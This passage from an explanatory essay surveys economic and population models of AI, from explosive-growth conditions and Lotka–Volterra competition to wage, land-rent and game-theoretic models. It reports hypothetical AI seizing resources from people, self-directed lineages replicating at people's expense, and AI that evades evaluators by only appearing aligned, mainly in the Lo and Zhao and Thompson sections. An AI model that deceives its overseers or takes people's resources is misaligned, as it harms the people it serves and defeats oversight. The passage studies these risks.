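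The remaining argument combines AI workers with new ideas. In the idea equation from the third section, λ/β measures how strongly research effort raises technology in the long run, and is about 0.32 for the US economy. Suppose output is proportional to technology times capital to the power κ, where capital includes AI workers. Growth is hyperbolic if

λ/β + κ > 1

If AI can do all work, doubling the machines doubles output, so κ is 1 and the condition holds. It would still hold if κ were 0.7.

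Restrepo uses a similar idea equation and finds no explosion. Output in his model grows at (1 + 1/β) times the growth rate of compute, so with β = 3 it grows a third faster than compute. But he assumes that compute grows at a fixed rate regardless of output. If the economy instead invested a constant share of its output in compute, faster output growth would speed up compute growth, and his equations would meet Erdil and Besiroglu's condition. The disagreement is therefore about whether anything outside the model limits how fast the world can build chips.

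### Objections and replies

The most common objection is that unautomated tasks will hold back the rest. Some prominent economists expect far smaller effects than GATE's. Potlogea and Ho cite Daron Acemoglu's view that AI will add less than 2% to US output over ten years. They reply that even with underinvestment in research, uncertain investors and workers who can't change tasks all three added to the model, growth is still 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks, and becomes explosive around full automation.

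Their reply depends on how easily workers can change jobs, as well as on the elasticity. In the rough calculation above, automating another fifth of tasks raised output by 51%. With ρ at −5, where tasks are very strong complements, the gain is 22% if displaced workers can move to the remaining tasks and 3% if they can't. Bottlenecks are therefore a much stronger objection when people are slow to change jobs, at least until automation is nearly complete.

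Investors' behaviour is also evidence against GATE. The model implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, 50 times the $500 billion promised for OpenAI's Stargate data centres. Potlogea and Ho suggest that investors may be too cautious, may expect regulation, or may be unable to capture most of the benefits. They also accept that investors may see something important that the model leaves out. Adding investor uncertainty and underinvestment in research to the model lowers initial AI investment from 24% of world output to 15%, which leaves most of the gap unexplained.

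Physical work may be the most serious bottleneck in the near term. Korinek and colleagues find that automated research raises labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030, even in their extreme scenario, because research still needs physical tasks such as running experiments. They regard this as a lower bound, since the model omits some of the feedback between research and automation. It also excludes rapid progress in robotics, so it can't show how long the bottleneck would last.

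Governments could restrict AI, or customers could insist on human service. Erdil and Besiroglu take regulation seriously but think that preventing explosive growth would require lasting coordination between countries, each with a strong incentive to defect. They find the argument from customers' preferences less convincing. Restrepo asks whether anyone would refuse a sick child a far better AI doctor in order to have a human one. His example is persuasive for medicine, but less so for live music, where the performer is part of what people pay for.

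Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds to widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. They caution against placing much confidence in this estimate because it comes from applying growth models to conditions far outside the data that support them.

Land, minerals and energy could limit growth even if AI did every task. Korinek and Suh take their slowest scenario, in which wages otherwise rise forever, and add a fixed resource that accounts for 10% of output. Wages then peak after about ten years, and labour stops being scarce after 25, although some tasks always remain for people. The economy eventually stops growing. Erdil and Besiroglu respond that critics who appeal to such limits rarely calculate how soon those limits would take effect.

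## Competition between people and AI for limited resources

A fixed resource can slow growth, and it may also cause the human population to shrink. If people and AI both need the same land or energy, more AI leaves less for people. The minimal model can't represent this decline because its population grows at 1% a year regardless of compute.

### The Lotka–Volterra equations

Ecologists study competition between species with a pair of equations named after Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra. Each is a logistic equation, like the one in the first section, with an extra term for the competitor. With N people and M units of AI, they are

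change in N per year = r₁N × (1 − (N + w₁M)/K₁)

change in M per year = r₂M × (1 − (M + w₂N)/K₂)

K₁ and K₂ are carrying capacities, the largest numbers of people and of AI units that the resource could sustain if the other were absent. The term r₁N represents exponential growth at rate r₁. The fraction (N + w₁M)/K₁ is the share of people's capacity already in use. Growth slows as this share rises, stops when it reaches 1 and turns negative above that.

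The weight w₁ converts AI units into an equivalent number of people. If w₁ is 0.05, twenty AI units crowd people as much as one extra person does. In the second equation, w₂ converts people into an equivalent number of AI units. Both weights rest on the premise, stated in a West Virginia University lecture, that adding a competitor has the same kind of effect as adding a member of the same species, though the effect may be larger or smaller.

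When AI has filled its capacity and only a few people are left, the fraction in the first equation is about w₁K₂/K₁, so people can increase if w₁ is below K₁/K₂. Similarly, when people have filled their capacity, a few AI units can increase if w₂ is below K₂/K₁. *Populations & Ecosystems* uses these two thresholds to separate the four possible outcomes.

For example, if the carrying capacities are 10 billion for people and 100 billion for AI, the thresholds are 0.1 for w₁ and 10 for w₂.

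| Weight of an AI unit on people | Weight of a person on AI | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | Both persist, with 5.3 billion people and 94.7 billion AI units |
| 0.2 | 1 | AI excludes people |
| 0.05 | 20 | People exclude AI |
| 0.2 | 20 | The starting point decides which side survives |

In the first row, competition reduces the human population by almost half and the AI population by about 5%, compared with what each could reach without the other. Neither side can eliminate the other, because each limits its own growth more than its competitor's.

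The University of Sheffield's *Interacting populations 1* applies the competition equations to squirrels in Britain, where greys are replacing reds, and notes that a squirrelpox virus plays a significant part. A competition model can therefore correctly predict which species will win while leaving out part of the cause.

### Growth rates and the final outcome

The thresholds don't depend on the growth rates r₁ and r₂. These rates affect how soon the system reaches its end state but not which state it reaches, except where the outcome depends on the starting point. The runs below start with 8 billion people and 1 billion AI units. The human population can grow by at most 2% a year, and a person's weight on AI is 1.

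| Years elapsed | People (billions), AI weight 0.05, AI growth up to 50% | People (billions), AI weight 0.2, AI growth up to 50% | People (billions), AI weight 0.2, AI growth up to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 20 | 7.9 | 6.1 | 8.5 |
| 40 | 7.2 | 3.5 | 8.7 |
| 100 | 6.2 | 0.9 | 6.4 |
| 200 | 5.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Eventually | 5.3 | 0 | 0 |

Slowing AI growth to a tenth of its original rate lets people survive several decades longer, but they still die out. In the uncoupled exponential models of the first section, the growth rates determined almost everything, including which stock ended up larger. Here, a slowdown helps people in the long run only if they use the extra time to change the weights or the capacities.

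The exception is when each side could keep the other out. With weights of 0.2 and 20, and a starting point of 1 billion people and 8 billion AI units, people win if both sides have the same maximum growth rate. If AI can grow ten times as fast, it fills the available space first, and people die out.

The weights also describe how far the two sides use the same resource. If both depend on a single resource and an AI unit uses a tenth of what a person uses, the weights are exactly 0.1 and 10. This is on the border between the four outcomes, and any mix that uses up the resource can last. Ecologists use a separate rule for two species limited by a single resource. They predict that the species able to survive on the lowest level of that resource will exclude the other. The economic argument below has much the same form, with wages and rents in place of the weights.

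### Wages and rents with a fixed amount of land

In *The rise of artificially intelligent agents* (Darden School of Business), Anton Korinek describes people and intelligent machines as entities that both absorb scarce resources to survive. He and Joseph Stiglitz model the effect on wages with a production function that combines capital and labour, where labour is the sum of human and machine work. If capital stays fixed, adding a machine worker lowers wages, and the owners of capital gain exactly what existing workers lose. If capital grows in proportion to labour, wages can return to their old level, much as they stay flat in the minimal model.

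Land changes this result because its supply is fixed. In the illustration below, labour receives 60% of output, capital 30% and land 10%. Capital grows in proportion to the workforce, the human population stays constant, and there is one plot of land per person.

| Total workforce, relative to people alone | Output per person | Wage | Rent of one plot | Plots a wage can rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
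| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6 |
| 10 | 7.9 | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 63 | 0.38 | 6.3 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 501 | 0.30 | 50 | 0.006 |

A thousandfold increase in the workforce only halves the wage measured in ordinary goods, but it reduces the wage measured in land a thousandfold. Better technology would raise output, wages and rents by the same percentage, so it would change every column except the first and last. People who need land for food and housing could afford less and less of it, unless technology also reduced the amount of land each person needs.

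For goods, technology can outweigh the effect of scarce land, but in this example it has to improve by about 7% each time the workforce doubles. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, thinks progress could be fast enough to keep wages up for many years, but doubts it can continue indefinitely. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per worker by about 10^129, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

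Once technology stops improving, more AI pushes wages down towards the cost of maintaining a worker. In Malthus's economy of people alone, that cost was human subsistence. If AI can do every job, it becomes the cost of the energy AI needs, which could be much lower. Barnett guesses there is a one in three chance of wages falling below human subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. Trammell and Korinek, however, find that wages may rise or fall under full automation, depending partly on how important natural resources are.

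### Hanson's copyable minds

Wages can also fall because the machine that could replace a worker gets cheaper. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* derives this in the 2001 model discussed in earlier sections. Once intelligent machines are worth building, competition sets the wage equal to the yearly cost of owning one, which is interest plus the machine's loss of value as newer ones become cheaper.

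With interest at 5% and computer prices halving every two years, that yearly cost is about 40% of the purchase price. For the $15,000 brain-equivalent computer from the previous section, that is roughly $6,000 a year. Ten years later, the same work would pay about $190 a year. Electricity and software would add to both figures.

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) describes an earlier and more vivid version, in which software reproduces a particular person's brain closely enough to do that person's job. Hanson calls these minds uploads. An upload can be copied as soon as somebody pays for the hardware, and the copy needs no childhood or training.

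His example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer. She is willing to be copied as long as each new copy would earn enough to repay its hardware loan and have a life worth living. Every copy adds to the supply of lawyers, which lowers the wage. If even a few such uploads exist, and nobody stops them, copying continues until the wage is close to the lowest that any of them will accept. A large fraction of all contract lawyers may then be copies of one person.

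People's reluctance to work for very little might stop wages from falling all the way to subsistence. Hanson thinks this limit would weaken, because the uploads willing to live on the least would make the most copies, and investors would seek them out. He doesn't expect them to become as poor as possible, since rest and new skills can earn back what they cost. He says in Gizmodo's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans* that the resulting wage would be the cost of the hardware, plus a share of the training costs and whatever extra it takes to get two uploads to compete for the job. If training one costs $100,000 and a million copies split that cost, each has to recover only ten cents.

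### From more AI to fewer people

Korinek and Stiglitz connect falling wages to population through what they call a Malthusian race, in which AI gets steadily better at producing output and cheaper to reproduce while human biology hardly changes. At first, most people benefit because AI makes many goods cheaper and the scarce inputs it uses, such as silicon, matter little to human survival.

As AI systems multiply, they add to the demand for land and energy. Rents rise, and people who live on wages have to spend more of their income on food and housing. Eventually some can't afford as many children as they want, and births fall below deaths. This can happen without starvation, because parents may stop having children when they can't give another child the space, education and prospects they hope for.

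The last step is the least certain. Since the demographic transition, higher incomes have been associated with smaller families, so falling wages might raise birth rates for a while, and high rents would have to outweigh that effect. Near subsistence, the Malthusian link between lower incomes and slower population growth is much harder to avoid.

An earlier step in the argument fails if only people do some kinds of work, for example because customers insist on it. In Hanson's 2001 model, when 5% of output is reserved for such work, wages rise in proportion to the economy, which still doubles every 27 months.

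The argument also assumes that AI does not need people and that it respects property. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) is among the models that drop the first assumption, while strategic models drop the second by letting AI choose whether to seize resources. Seizure can make coexistence impossible. *Evolution equations with applications to population dynamics* (Affili, 2021) adds attacks by one side to the Lotka–Volterra equations and finds that only one population survives in both possible scenarios.

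### Owning the resource

Low wages don't make people poor if they own what has become scarce. In the last row of the land table, someone who owns an average plot can earn 50 in rent, over 80 times the original wage. They could also live on the plot, whatever its market price.

As in the minimal model, owning capital protects people. Over ten years in Hanson's 2001 model, the wage falls to about a thirtieth of its starting level, but output rises about 90-fold, as does the income of anyone who keeps a fixed share of all capital. Hanson's view, as Bryan Caplan summarises it in *What the Future Holds*, is that people go on consuming well above subsistence while a far larger population of machines earns only enough to keep running.

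People who own nothing don't share in this. In 1994, Hanson advised people to diversify early, for example by exchanging a fraction of their future wages for shares in a mutual fund. Such a trade becomes less attractive to buyers once they expect wages to collapse.

Korinek and Stiglitz think people who own land would be tempted to sell it, because they may be less patient than AI, and because AI may earn more from the same land and so be willing to pay more for it. They suggest forbidding people to transfer some of their land, which would create a kind of human "reservation" in an economy dominated by AI. Energy is used up, so people would need a permanent right to a continuing supply. These protections would work only if AI, or whoever controls it, continued to honour them.

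### Transfers

A government could instead tax the owners of scarce resources and pay everyone an income. In the last row of the land table, making up for the whole fall in wages would take 0.06% of output, but paying everyone enough to rent half a plot would take 5%, because land has become so expensive. Payments fixed in dollars or in ordinary goods could therefore leave people without enough space or food, and Korinek and Stiglitz propose adjusting them regularly as resource prices change.

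A land tax has the advantage that it can't reduce the amount of land. Taxing uploads would discourage some copying and slow growth, though Hanson expects total wealth to rise faster than it would without uploads. His main doubt is political, because governments would have to identify the people who lost out, and they have often missed opportunities to make everyone better off.

The effect of transfers also depends on who receives them. *Superintelligence 17*, a summary of Nick Bostrom's version of the argument, notes that if every new person or AI receives resources from a common pool, the population will probably grow until resources limit it. Paying a basic income to minds that anyone can copy would therefore recreate the problem. Transfers limited to people avoid this, as long as the human population doesn't grow too fast.

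### Comparative advantage

Another reply is that people will always have something to sell. Suppose that in an hour an AI worker can make 100 chairs or write 1,000 reports, and a person can make one chair or write one report. The AI worker gives up ten reports for each chair it makes, while the person gives up only one. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in chairs, despite being worse at both jobs. Both sides gain if the person makes chairs and sells them to the AI worker for between one and ten reports each.

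Comparative advantage guarantees a gain from trade, but it sets no minimum for the wage. The person earns at most a hundredth of the value of an AI worker's hour, so if that hour sells for $1, the person earns at most a cent. Barnett makes this objection, and *Why I'm worried about job loss* adds that comparative advantage doesn't determine the number of jobs or who receives the gains.

The strongest defence of the reply is that chips may be scarce. If they are so scarce that an hour of AI work is worth $10,000 elsewhere, nobody will use it to make chairs, and the person can earn up to $100 an hour making them. Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, says that people could keep well-paid jobs if there are limits on AI that don't apply to people, such as a shortage of compute or restrictions on the land and energy that data centres may use.

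This defence fails if the shared resource is what limits AI. When land and energy are scarce, they become more expensive for people as AI work becomes more valuable. If the energy that supports one person could run ten AI workers, the person would have to outbid all ten for it. A commenter on *AGI will not make labor worthless* concludes that people would then have a comparative advantage "only in theory", because the resources that sustain them would produce more if they were used to run AI. Smith's restrictions on data centres would prevent this, but they would do so by reserving resources for people, much as Korinek and Stiglitz propose.

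### Expanding the resource

The Lotka–Volterra model assumes constant carrying capacities, according to lecture notes from the University of Northern British Columbia. These limits may change, since new sources of energy or more productive farmland would raise them.

A larger resource doesn't necessarily save people. In the example where AI excludes them, doubling both carrying capacities leaves the threshold at 0.1 and AI's weight at 0.2, so people still die out. They would survive if their own capacity rose from 10 to more than 20 while AI's stayed at 100, or if AI's weight fell below 0.1. Putting data centres in deserts or in orbit instead of on farmland near cities would lower that weight, because they would take less from people.

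Expansion can also be too slow. Korinek and Stiglitz estimate that humanity uses about 0.1% of the energy the Earth receives from the sun, which leaves room for a thousandfold increase. If AI started out using as much energy as humanity does now and doubled its use every year, it would need all of that sunlight in ten years. At 10% growth a year, it would take about 72 years.

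## Models in which people and AI depend on each other

In the Lotka–Volterra equations, people and AI can only reduce each other's growth. But AI also needs people to build its hardware, supply its power and repair it. Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines would treat people kindly for this reason. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) similarly argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests only because they needed people to take part, a reason that disappears if AI can replace people.

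In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao turn Butler's suggestion into a model of two populations. They find that helpful behaviour spreads only if people give helpful AI more support than other AI. AI's need for people isn't enough to make it helpful. If helpful AI makes people more numerous or more capable, and people then support all AI equally, unhelpful AI gets the same support without helping.

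### Shared failures and restoration

Lo and Zhao count AI in instances, each of which is enough compute to run one copy of a reference model. A lineage is a group of instances that share a way of behaving, such as one developer's family of models. It grows when the money and attention it attracts lead to more instances. An AI generation is one cycle of training and deployment and lasts three months to a year, so a human generation contains 25 to 120 of them.

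Each AI instance is either self-directed or aligned. A self-directed instance puts everything it earns into replication. An aligned instance spends a fraction c of its earnings on a service that benefits people, such as public health, and so replicates less. Lineages that grow faster become more common, so the model doesn't require AI to want anything.

Each AI generation has a probability p of a shock that hits every instance at once, such as a flaw in shared software or a loss of power. After a shock, self-repair leaves h_A instances for each one that existed before. If people restore an instance, they add a further h_H. They restore an aligned instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they target their help.

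Alignment therefore works like insurance. Suppose shocks come in 5% of AI generations, alignment costs 10% of earnings, people restore only aligned instances (with h_H = 1), and AI can't repair itself. A fully self-directed lineage grows fastest until the first shock, which wipes it out. A fully aligned lineage survives every shock intact but produces 10% fewer new instances between shocks. A half-aligned lineage loses half its instances in each shock and produces 5% fewer new ones between shocks, but in the long run it outgrows both. It gains on the fully aligned lineage by an average of about 1.7% per AI generation, so after 200 generations it is typically 28 times as large.

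### The aligned share that selection favours

If people support AI only by restoring it after shocks, and s is above one-half, the share of aligned behaviour with the highest long-run growth is

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/(2s − 1)

Results below zero count as zero, and results above one count as one.

Lo and Zhao call p/c the hedge, since insurance is worth more when shocks are common and alignment takes few resources. The term containing 1 − s is leakage, the help that reaches self-directed instances by mistake. The term containing h_A/h_H is substitution, which measures how much self-repair replaces help from people.

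AI self-repair and inaccurate human targeting can each eliminate the hedge. If shocks come in 2% of AI generations and alignment costs 10%, selection favours no alignment once self-repair exceeds about a fifth of human restoration capacity, however accurately people target it. Even without self-repair, people would have to target restoration with more than 85.5% accuracy for selection to favour alignment.

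Lo and Zhao's main simulation uses p = 0.10, c = 0.20, s = 0.98 and h_A = 0.5. The hedge is then 0.5 and leakage is only 0.019, which leaves

f = 0.481 − 0.469/h_H

| Human restoration capacity (h_H) | Aligned share (f) |
|---|---|
| 0.97 or less | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 |
| 2.9 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.43 |
| Unlimited | 0.48 |

This formula assumes that instances in a lineage choose their behaviour independently, which is doubtful for copies of the same model. Lo and Zhao also consider the opposite extreme, in which all instances in a lineage behave the same way. The lineage then can't hedge by mixing aligned and unaligned behaviour, so selection favours either full alignment or none. With the values above, selection switches from one to the other when human restoration capacity reaches about 3.9.

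### How much alignment people need

An aligned share above zero may still be too low for people to survive. Lo and Zhao assume that the human population grows at a rate, per human generation, of

G + E × [f × benefit − (1 − f) × harm]

G is the growth rate without AI. E is people's exposure to AI, which rises with the number of AI instances per person and may level off at a maximum, E_max. Aligned activity benefits people and self-directed activity harms them. Setting growth to zero at maximum exposure gives the required share:

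required f = (harm − G/E_max)/(benefit + harm)

In the simulation, this threshold is 0.32. It would take that value if, for example, benefit and harm were each 1, E_max were 0.5 and G were 0.18. With these values and maximum exposure, the human population would shrink by 11% a generation if the aligned share were 0.20 and grow by 14% if it were 0.45.

The formula for f implies that selection favours a share of 0.32 or more only if human restoration capacity is above about 2.9. When capacity is between 0.97 and 2.9, some alignment persists, but people eventually die out if AI can outgrow them without their help.

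### Two runs that differ only in chance

In the simulation, human restoration capacity equals the size of the human population, in the model's units. At first there is little AI, so the human population grows and restoration capacity rises with it. AI multiplies at the same time, and once there is enough of it, the human population shrinks if the aligned share is below 0.32.

Lo and Zhao show two runs with the same parameters and starting point. In one run, five shocks hit during the first human generation and slow AI's growth. The aligned share passes 0.32 in generation 4, and the human population grows from then on. In the other run, only one shock hits in the first generation, so AI multiplies faster, and the human population starts to shrink before the aligned share reaches 0.32. Because fewer people are left to restore AI, it gains less from alignment. The aligned share therefore falls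 to zero, and the human population declines towards extinction.

People won the race within ten human generations in 52% of 1,000 random sequences of shocks. That figure applies only to this starting point and these parameters, and it assumes that AI behaviour moves to the favoured share at the start of every human generation. When Lo and Zhao simulated selection at its own pace in separate examples, the AI population typically took 12 to 45 human generations to come close to the favoured share. That is longer than the ten-generation race, so AI's initial aligned share could matter more than the share selection favours.

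### AI that cannot repair itself

If h_A is zero, the substitution term disappears and the aligned share no longer depends on the number of people, but it can still be too low. In a third run, with no self-repair and a targeting accuracy of 0.80, the share stays at 0.20. AI multiplies while the human population falls. Restoration capacity falls with the population, so each shock destroys more AI than the last. Eventually AI collapses, the human population recovers, and AI starts growing again.

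Lo and Zhao prove that AI without self-repair can't drive the human population to zero. If it did, restoration capacity would approach zero as people disappeared, and each shock would leave an ever smaller fraction of AI. Growth between shocks could not make up for losses that increase without limit. The amount of AI per person would therefore fall towards zero, AI's effect on people would vanish, and the human population would grow again, which contradicts the assumption.

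The proof requires exposure to have a maximum, and it doesn't limit how low the human population can fall along the way. In these equations, a population can fall to a thousandth of a person and still recover, but a real population would already be extinct.

A little self-repair can also remove the protection. Without any human help, a self-directed lineage grows in the long run if

p × ln(h_A) + (1 − p) × ln(m) > 0

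where m is the number of new instances that each instance produces in a normal generation. With p = 0.05 and m = 1.5, a lineage meets this condition if about one instance in 2,200 survives each shock.

### How alignment comes undone

In the simulated race, restoration works like a software patch, which can serve every instance at once. If restoration is a limited amount of work, a growing AI population leaves less of it for each instance. Suppose people can provide R units in total after each shock, so that h_H is R divided by the number of instances. With the simulation's other values, selection favours an aligned share of 0.43 when there are 0.1R instances. That share drops to 0.29 after the number of instances doubles twice, and to zero after four doublings. If the number of instances grew 2.6-fold a year, as the world's stock of compute recently did, four doublings would take less than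 three years, though behaviour would change much more slowly.

AI lineages can also invest in their own repair. In an example from Lo and Zhao, a lineage gains nine units of restoration through alignment for each unit of earnings it gives up. If investing that unit in self-repair yields less than nine units of restoration, selection favours an aligned share of about 0.45 and no investment in self-repair. If it yields more, the aligned share drops straight to zero.

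People may also stop targeting. Checking how AI behaves takes effort, while everyone may benefit from aligned AI. Lo and Zhao treat targeting as a heritable habit. If its benefits are fully shared, people who don't target have a slight advantage, and natural selection gradually eliminates the habit. If those who target keep part of the benefit, the habit can survive, but only if enough people already have it.

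With the simulation's values and no AI self-repair, the aligned share falls below 0.32 when fewer than about 74% of people target, and reaches zero when about 49% do. If targeting lowered people's growth rate by 0.01 per generation, natural selection would take about 113 generations, or roughly 3,000 years, to reduce the proportion who target from 90% to 74%. Free-riding is a more immediate danger if people can choose to stop targeting, or if a company that checks its AI carefully loses business to one that doesn't.

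Restricting which AI systems developers may deploy can favour alignment for a time. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, alignment reduces growth by 10%, evaluators misjudge one instance in ten, and a self-directed instance can reliably pass as aligned by giving up 15% of its growth. A 10% cut to the growth of AI judged self-directed is too small to favour aligned AI, but a 30% cut is enough. A 90% cut favours AI that only looks aligned, because evaluators sometimes penalise aligned AI by mistake but never catch the imitation.

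The effects of such control may also wear off slowly enough to mislead people. In three simulations of the period after restrictions end, the average aligned share over the first human generation was at least 0.87, but the long-run shares ranged from 0.20 to 0.48.

### Rewards between shocks

Lo and Zhao tested how often selection favours enough alignment by drawing 400,000 combinations of parameters from ranges they call illustrative. It did so in only 2.4% of the combinations, even when AI could not repair itself. Making shocks more frequent raised this share to 11.9%. These percentages are not probabilities of human survival, because nobody knows how often such shocks will happen or how strongly AI will affect population growth.

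Rewarding AI in normal times made a larger difference. When people also gave extra resources worth 20% of normal growth to the instances they favoured, 36.4% of combinations passed. If the reward is large enough to offset what an instance loses by being aligned, selection favours full alignment, regardless of how common shocks are or how well AI repairs itself. With the main simulation's values, a reward of about 21% is enough.

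Customers already pay for AI that is useful to them, so leaving out rewards makes the main simulation pessimistic. But the total reward has to grow as fast as the AI population, so it may become unaffordable. What customers pay for may also differ from what helps the human population as a whole.

### Doubts about the human growth equation

Lo and Zhao acknowledge that they don't derive human growth from production, consumption or competition for resources. They assume that self-directed AI harms people, though it could in principle be harmless. Competition for land and energy would be one reason to expect harm, but the amount of harm would then depend on how much land and energy AI uses.

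The equation also assumes that the human population would grow forever without AI. It includes no carrying capacity, so in runs where people and AI coexist, both grow without limit. The United Nations expects world population to peak this century. If G in the example above were −0.05 instead of 0.18, a decline of about 0.2% a year, the required share would rise from 0.32 to 0.55. That is a larger share than selection can favour in the simulated case, even with unlimited restoration capacity. The proof that AI without self-repair can't eliminate people would also fail, because people would keep declining after AI collapsed.

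Helpful AI might lower birth rates by making people richer, as rising incomes have done since the demographic transition. The equation assumes the opposite, so its results are more convincing as an account of when AI has a reason to help people than as a prediction of population size.

### Governed mutualism

In Lo and Zhao's model, governance appears only as a penalty on AI's growth. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) instead treats governance as a variable that changes over time, along with human viability, AI development and conflict. Human viability and AI development raise each other, governance restrains conflict, and a lopsided relationship between people and AI increases it.

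| Scenario | Coexistence index | AI domination index | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate governance | 0.991 | 0 | 0.060 |
| No governance | 0.320 | 0.452 | 0.374 |
| Excessive governance | 0.352 | 0 | 0.207 |

Without governance, human viability collapses and AI dominates. Excessive governance prevents domination but holds back AI development. It scores low on coexistence partly because the index is defined to be high only when human viability, AI development and governance are all high. Someone who cared only about human viability could rank the scenarios differently.

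Chakraborty also ran the model from 1,225 starting points, of which 52.5% led to coexistence, 40.5% to AI domination and 7% to a state of little benefit to either side. The first figure is close to Lo and Zhao's 52% only by coincidence, since theirs is a share of shock sequences rather than starting points. The initial level of AI development mattered most, and the system usually ended in domination if AI started out too advanced. Coexistence could also fail when the benefits became one-sided, so increasing what AI gained from people helped only up to a point.

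Mutual benefit can itself make a system unstable, as a simpler pair of equations shows:

change in H = 1 − H + wA

change in A = 1 − A + wH

H and A are the levels of people and AI, and w is how strongly each supports the other. Both levels settle at 1/(1 − w), which is 2 when w is 0.5 and 10 when w is 0.9. If w is 1 or more, mutual support is enough to overcome the limits on each side, and both levels grow forever.

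Chakraborty's equations contain an extra term that prevents unlimited growth. Chakraborty also proves that the system always reaches the same resting point if self-limits, governance and penalties on conflict together outweigh mutual support. This result can't apply to the simulations above, where different starting points lead to different outcomes. It also doesn't ensure that people do well, because Chakraborty defines any resting point as a "coexistence equilibrium". The model's variables have no agreed real-world measures, and Chakraborty presents the simulations as tests of the theory's internal consistency.

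### Human skill and AI capability

People could also become less capable even if their numbers don't fall. In *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026) model how human skill, data quality and AI capability affect one another. In their model, skilled people produce good data, which improves AI. But people who rely on AI practise less and lose skill, and AI-generated text lowers the quality of the data used to train later models.

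If u is the share of mental work that people hand over to AI, human skill H changes by

a(1 − u) − buH + r

The constants a and b set how fast people gain and lose skill, and r is outside help such as education. The table gives the levels at which skill and capability settle when r is zero and every other constant in the model is 1. Data quality ends up equal to human skill in each case.

| Reliance on AI (u) | Human skill | AI capability |
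|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 20 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 |
| 80% | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 80%, with r = 1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |

Heavy reliance and too little correction therefore harm both people and AI. Education, careful data selection and better model design can offset this. Wu and colleagues describe a critical level of reliance beyond which the good outcome becomes unstable. But with u held fixed, their equations have a single stable resting point at every level of reliance above zero, so reducing reliance would reverse the damage. The threshold they plot marks where the decline is steepest.

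The model assumes that AI-generated text only harms the data, so it also implies that AI would be most capable if hardly anyone used it. But AI has improved rapidly while its use has spread. The model also has no separate term for compute, the main driver of capability at the frontier. Wu and colleagues describe the model as conceptual and have not validated it against data.

*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI can strengthen or weaken human thinking. It tracks fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems, and crystallized intelligence, which is accumulated knowledge and skill. The two support each other, and AI changes how strongly they do so. The ceiling on AI capability depends partly on human ability.

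AI's influence in this model follows an S-shaped curve. If R is AI capability divided by human capability, influence as a fraction of its maximum is

R⁴/(R⁴ + 1)

The reference AI system has an R of 0.54, which gives it 8% of the maximum influence. Influence rises to 50% of the maximum at R = 1 and 94% at R = 2. Small effects today would therefore be a poor guide to later ones, but only because of the curve Jolakoski and colleagues chose.

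A true tipping point is possible here. Under some parameter values, the stable state in which both abilities are positive disappears if fluid reasoning contributes too little to building knowledge. Under others, accumulated knowledge starts to hinder fluid reasoning, and both abilities rise and fall in a repeating cycle.

The evidence doesn't yet show which of these cases, if any, applies. Jolakoski and colleagues cite a four-month study of 54 adults in which participants who wrote essays with AI were worse at recalling quotations from their essays immediately afterwards. This is a short-term effect on one task, and they treat lasting cognitive decline as a hypothesis.

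## Strategic models of trade, seizure and restraint

In the models so far, people and AI follow fixed rules, and in Lo and Zhao's model helpful AI spreads or disappears by selection, without anyone choosing. Once the parties can choose, growth depends on what each expects the other to do. People will open a mine only if they expect to keep enough of the ore, so fear of theft can reduce output before any theft happens.

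A game consists of players, the choices open to each, and the result of every combination of choices. A payoff is a number that measures how good a result is for one player. Backward induction solves a game by starting at the end. It finds the last player's best choice, then the best choice of the player before, who can foresee what the last player will do, and so on back to the first move.

### Trade or steal

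Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, considers an AI that is far more capable than any person and gives no weight to human welfare. It wants zinc to make paperclips, and people own the zinc. It can buy the zinc or steal it. If it steals, people can punish it or do nothing. The AI's payoffs have the order

unpunished theft > trade > punished theft

Suppose the AI gets 8 from stealing unpunished, 5 from trading and −3 from stealing and being punished. People lose 6 if they let a theft go, but only 2 if they recover the zinc and punish the AI, so they would punish a theft. The AI therefore expects −3 from stealing and 5 from trading, so it trades. If people lost 9 by punishing the AI, they would let the theft go, and the AI would steal. A harsher punishment wouldn't help in that case, because the AI knows that people won't use it.

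Thompson then takes away people's defences one at a time. In the next game the AI is too strong to punish, but it has rivals, and people can move their production to a rival's territory. The local AI may then prefer to take a little every year, since taking everything would drive people away. Thompson calls this a "market for theft". It protects people only if some rival would take less, perhaps because it has less use for zinc. If every AI took everything, or if they colluded, people would gain nothing by moving.

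### Taking everything once or a share for ever

If a ruler has no rivals, people have no other ruler to move to. Thompson argues that they may still avoid the worst outcomes, because a ruler who expects to go on taking from the same people has a reason to keep them productive. The economist Mancur Olson called this an encompassing interest.

Let S be what the AI gets in the year it takes everything, s what it can steal in each later year, and T what it gets each year from a tax that leaves people willing to work. The discount factor δ is the value today of one unit received next year. The two policies are worth

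taxing: T/(1 − δ)

stealing: S + δs/(1 − δ)

Taxing is at least as good if

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

Suppose people produce 100 a year and the AI can tax 40 of it for ever. If it takes all 100 now, people produce nothing afterwards. Then S is 100, T is 40 and s is zero, so the AI taxes if δ is at least 0.6, which means a discount rate of at most 1/0.6 − 1, or about 67% a year. At higher rates, it takes everything at once. If people still produced 10 a year for the AI to steal after the first seizure, the threshold would fall to a discount rate of 50%.

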